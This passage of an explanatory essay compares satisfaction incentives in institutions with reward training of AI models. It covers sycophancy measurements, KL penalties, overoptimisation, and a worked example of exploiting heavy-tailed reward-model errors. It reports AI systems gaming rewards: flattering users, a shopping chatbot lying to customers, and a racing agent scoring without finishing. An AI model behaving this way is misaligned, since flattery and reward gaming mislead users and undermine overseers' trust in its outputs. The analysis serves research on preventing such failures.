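| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | under 1% |

A company that measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy-first instructions and miss their drawbacks. The combined instructions look better, but the researchers wrote them to suit their own ten rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests. The researchers also changed the models' instructions, not their training, so the experiment shows the value of a second measure but not how to weight two rewards.

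Anthropic reported a milder version of the same trade-off in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it gave discouraging, dismissive or moralising ("wet blanket") answers slightly more often.

A weighted total lets a model offset coldness with accuracy, or flattery with charm. A minimum standard on each measure would prevent this, just as England's rule on teaching awards stops a university with poor outcomes from winning Gold. OpenAI's promise to block releases over bad behaviour is such a standard, but the company applies it to the finished model and not to each answer during training.

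### Penalties for straying from the starting model

Institutions weaken a satisfaction score's influence by paying less for it. AI developers do something similar by limiting how far training can move a model. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance, called the KL divergence, measures how much the trained model's word choices differ from the starting model's. A large β acts like a small bonus in that it keeps the model close to where it began.

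The penalty exists because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. In 2023 Gao and colleagues found that as training moved a model further from its original version, its predicted reward kept rising but its real performance eventually began to fall. They called this problem overoptimisation. Developers can also stop training before performance falls.

Early stopping works only if the developer has some measure of real performance. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, satisfaction kept rising while customers did worse, so a developer watching satisfaction alone would have had no reason to stop training.

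Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail, depending on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The penalty works if such errors are extremely rare (a light tail) and the reward model's errors are unrelated to quality. If enormous errors are merely uncommon (a heavy tail), a model can earn unlimited reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and no more useful.

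An example shows why. Suppose training looks for a cheap way to raise the average reward by 10 points. The model could behave exactly as before and occasionally give a worthless answer that the reward model scores absurdly highly. The penalty for doing so is roughly

p × log(p / q)

where p is how often the trained model gives that kind of answer and q is how often the starting model did. With a heavy tail, let q be 1/R² for answers that score at least R. With a light tail, let it be e⁻ᴿ.

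| Score of the worthless answer (R) | How often the model must give it (p) | Penalty, heavy tail | Penalty, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 0.09 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.0002 | about 10 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, exploiting them brings almost no penalty as they grow, so raising the penalty's weight, β, doesn't reliably prevent it. If they are light-tailed, the penalty stays about as large as the gain.

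Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were very rare. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have incurred a penalty of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the failure they had proved possible was not a danger for that model, at least with the search method they used. They warned that future reward models may have heavier tails, and that errors in practice are probably related to quality. Capping the reward prevents this failure, just as a limit on bonuses removes the incentive to chase the last few points.

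The penalty has another weakness, unrelated to tails. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and Yang and colleagues found that models are already sycophantic when preference training begins. A hospital that drops its bonus can hope that nurses will rely on their training and concern for patients, but a model held near its starting point falls back on the habits it had there, including flattery.

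### Easier to rerun, harder to restrain

AI developers can test and reverse changes more easily than hospitals or universities can. Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same starting model and changed only the timing of the ratings, so they could attribute any difference to that change. A university can't run that comparison on a single lecturer. Pulipaka and colleagues can give every new model the same 500 scenarios, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, which hadn't been through the training that rewarded flattery. It would be harder to change the habits of staff who have spent years pleading for a 10.

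Quick, easy experiments help only if they measure the right thing, however, and OpenAI's trial with users gave a misleading result. Mistakes can also spread quickly. The bad update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, whereas a badly designed bonus at one hospital affects only that hospital's patients.

Training searches for a high score far more thoroughly than a person would. Some managers won't bribe customers and some doctors won't prescribe needless antibiotics, whatever their bonus. Frankel and Kartik's model assumes that people differ in this way. Nothing in training itself rules out such methods. Kwa and colleagues describe a program from 2016 that learned to play a racing video game and got a high score without finishing the course. A human player would have known that the point was to finish. Language models learn a good deal about human norms from the text they read, but training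 can weaken a norm if breaking it earns more reward, as the shopping chatbot's lies about televisions show.

Raters are also losing some of their ability to check the work. A patient can judge whether a nurse explained a new tablet, and a shopper eventually finds out whether a product is good. A rater comparing two long legal arguments or two complicated programs may have no practical way to tell which is right, and may judge by confidence, length and tone instead. Delaying the rating doesn't help if the mistake never becomes visible, and a checklist doesn't help if the rater can't verify its items.

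This makes measures kept out of training especially valuable. Developers can hold back a set of checkable tasks, an expert panel or a sycophancy test, and use it only to decide whether a finished model is good enough to release. But a team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes is slowly training on the test. Replacing the test regularly and having people outside the team run it would slow this.
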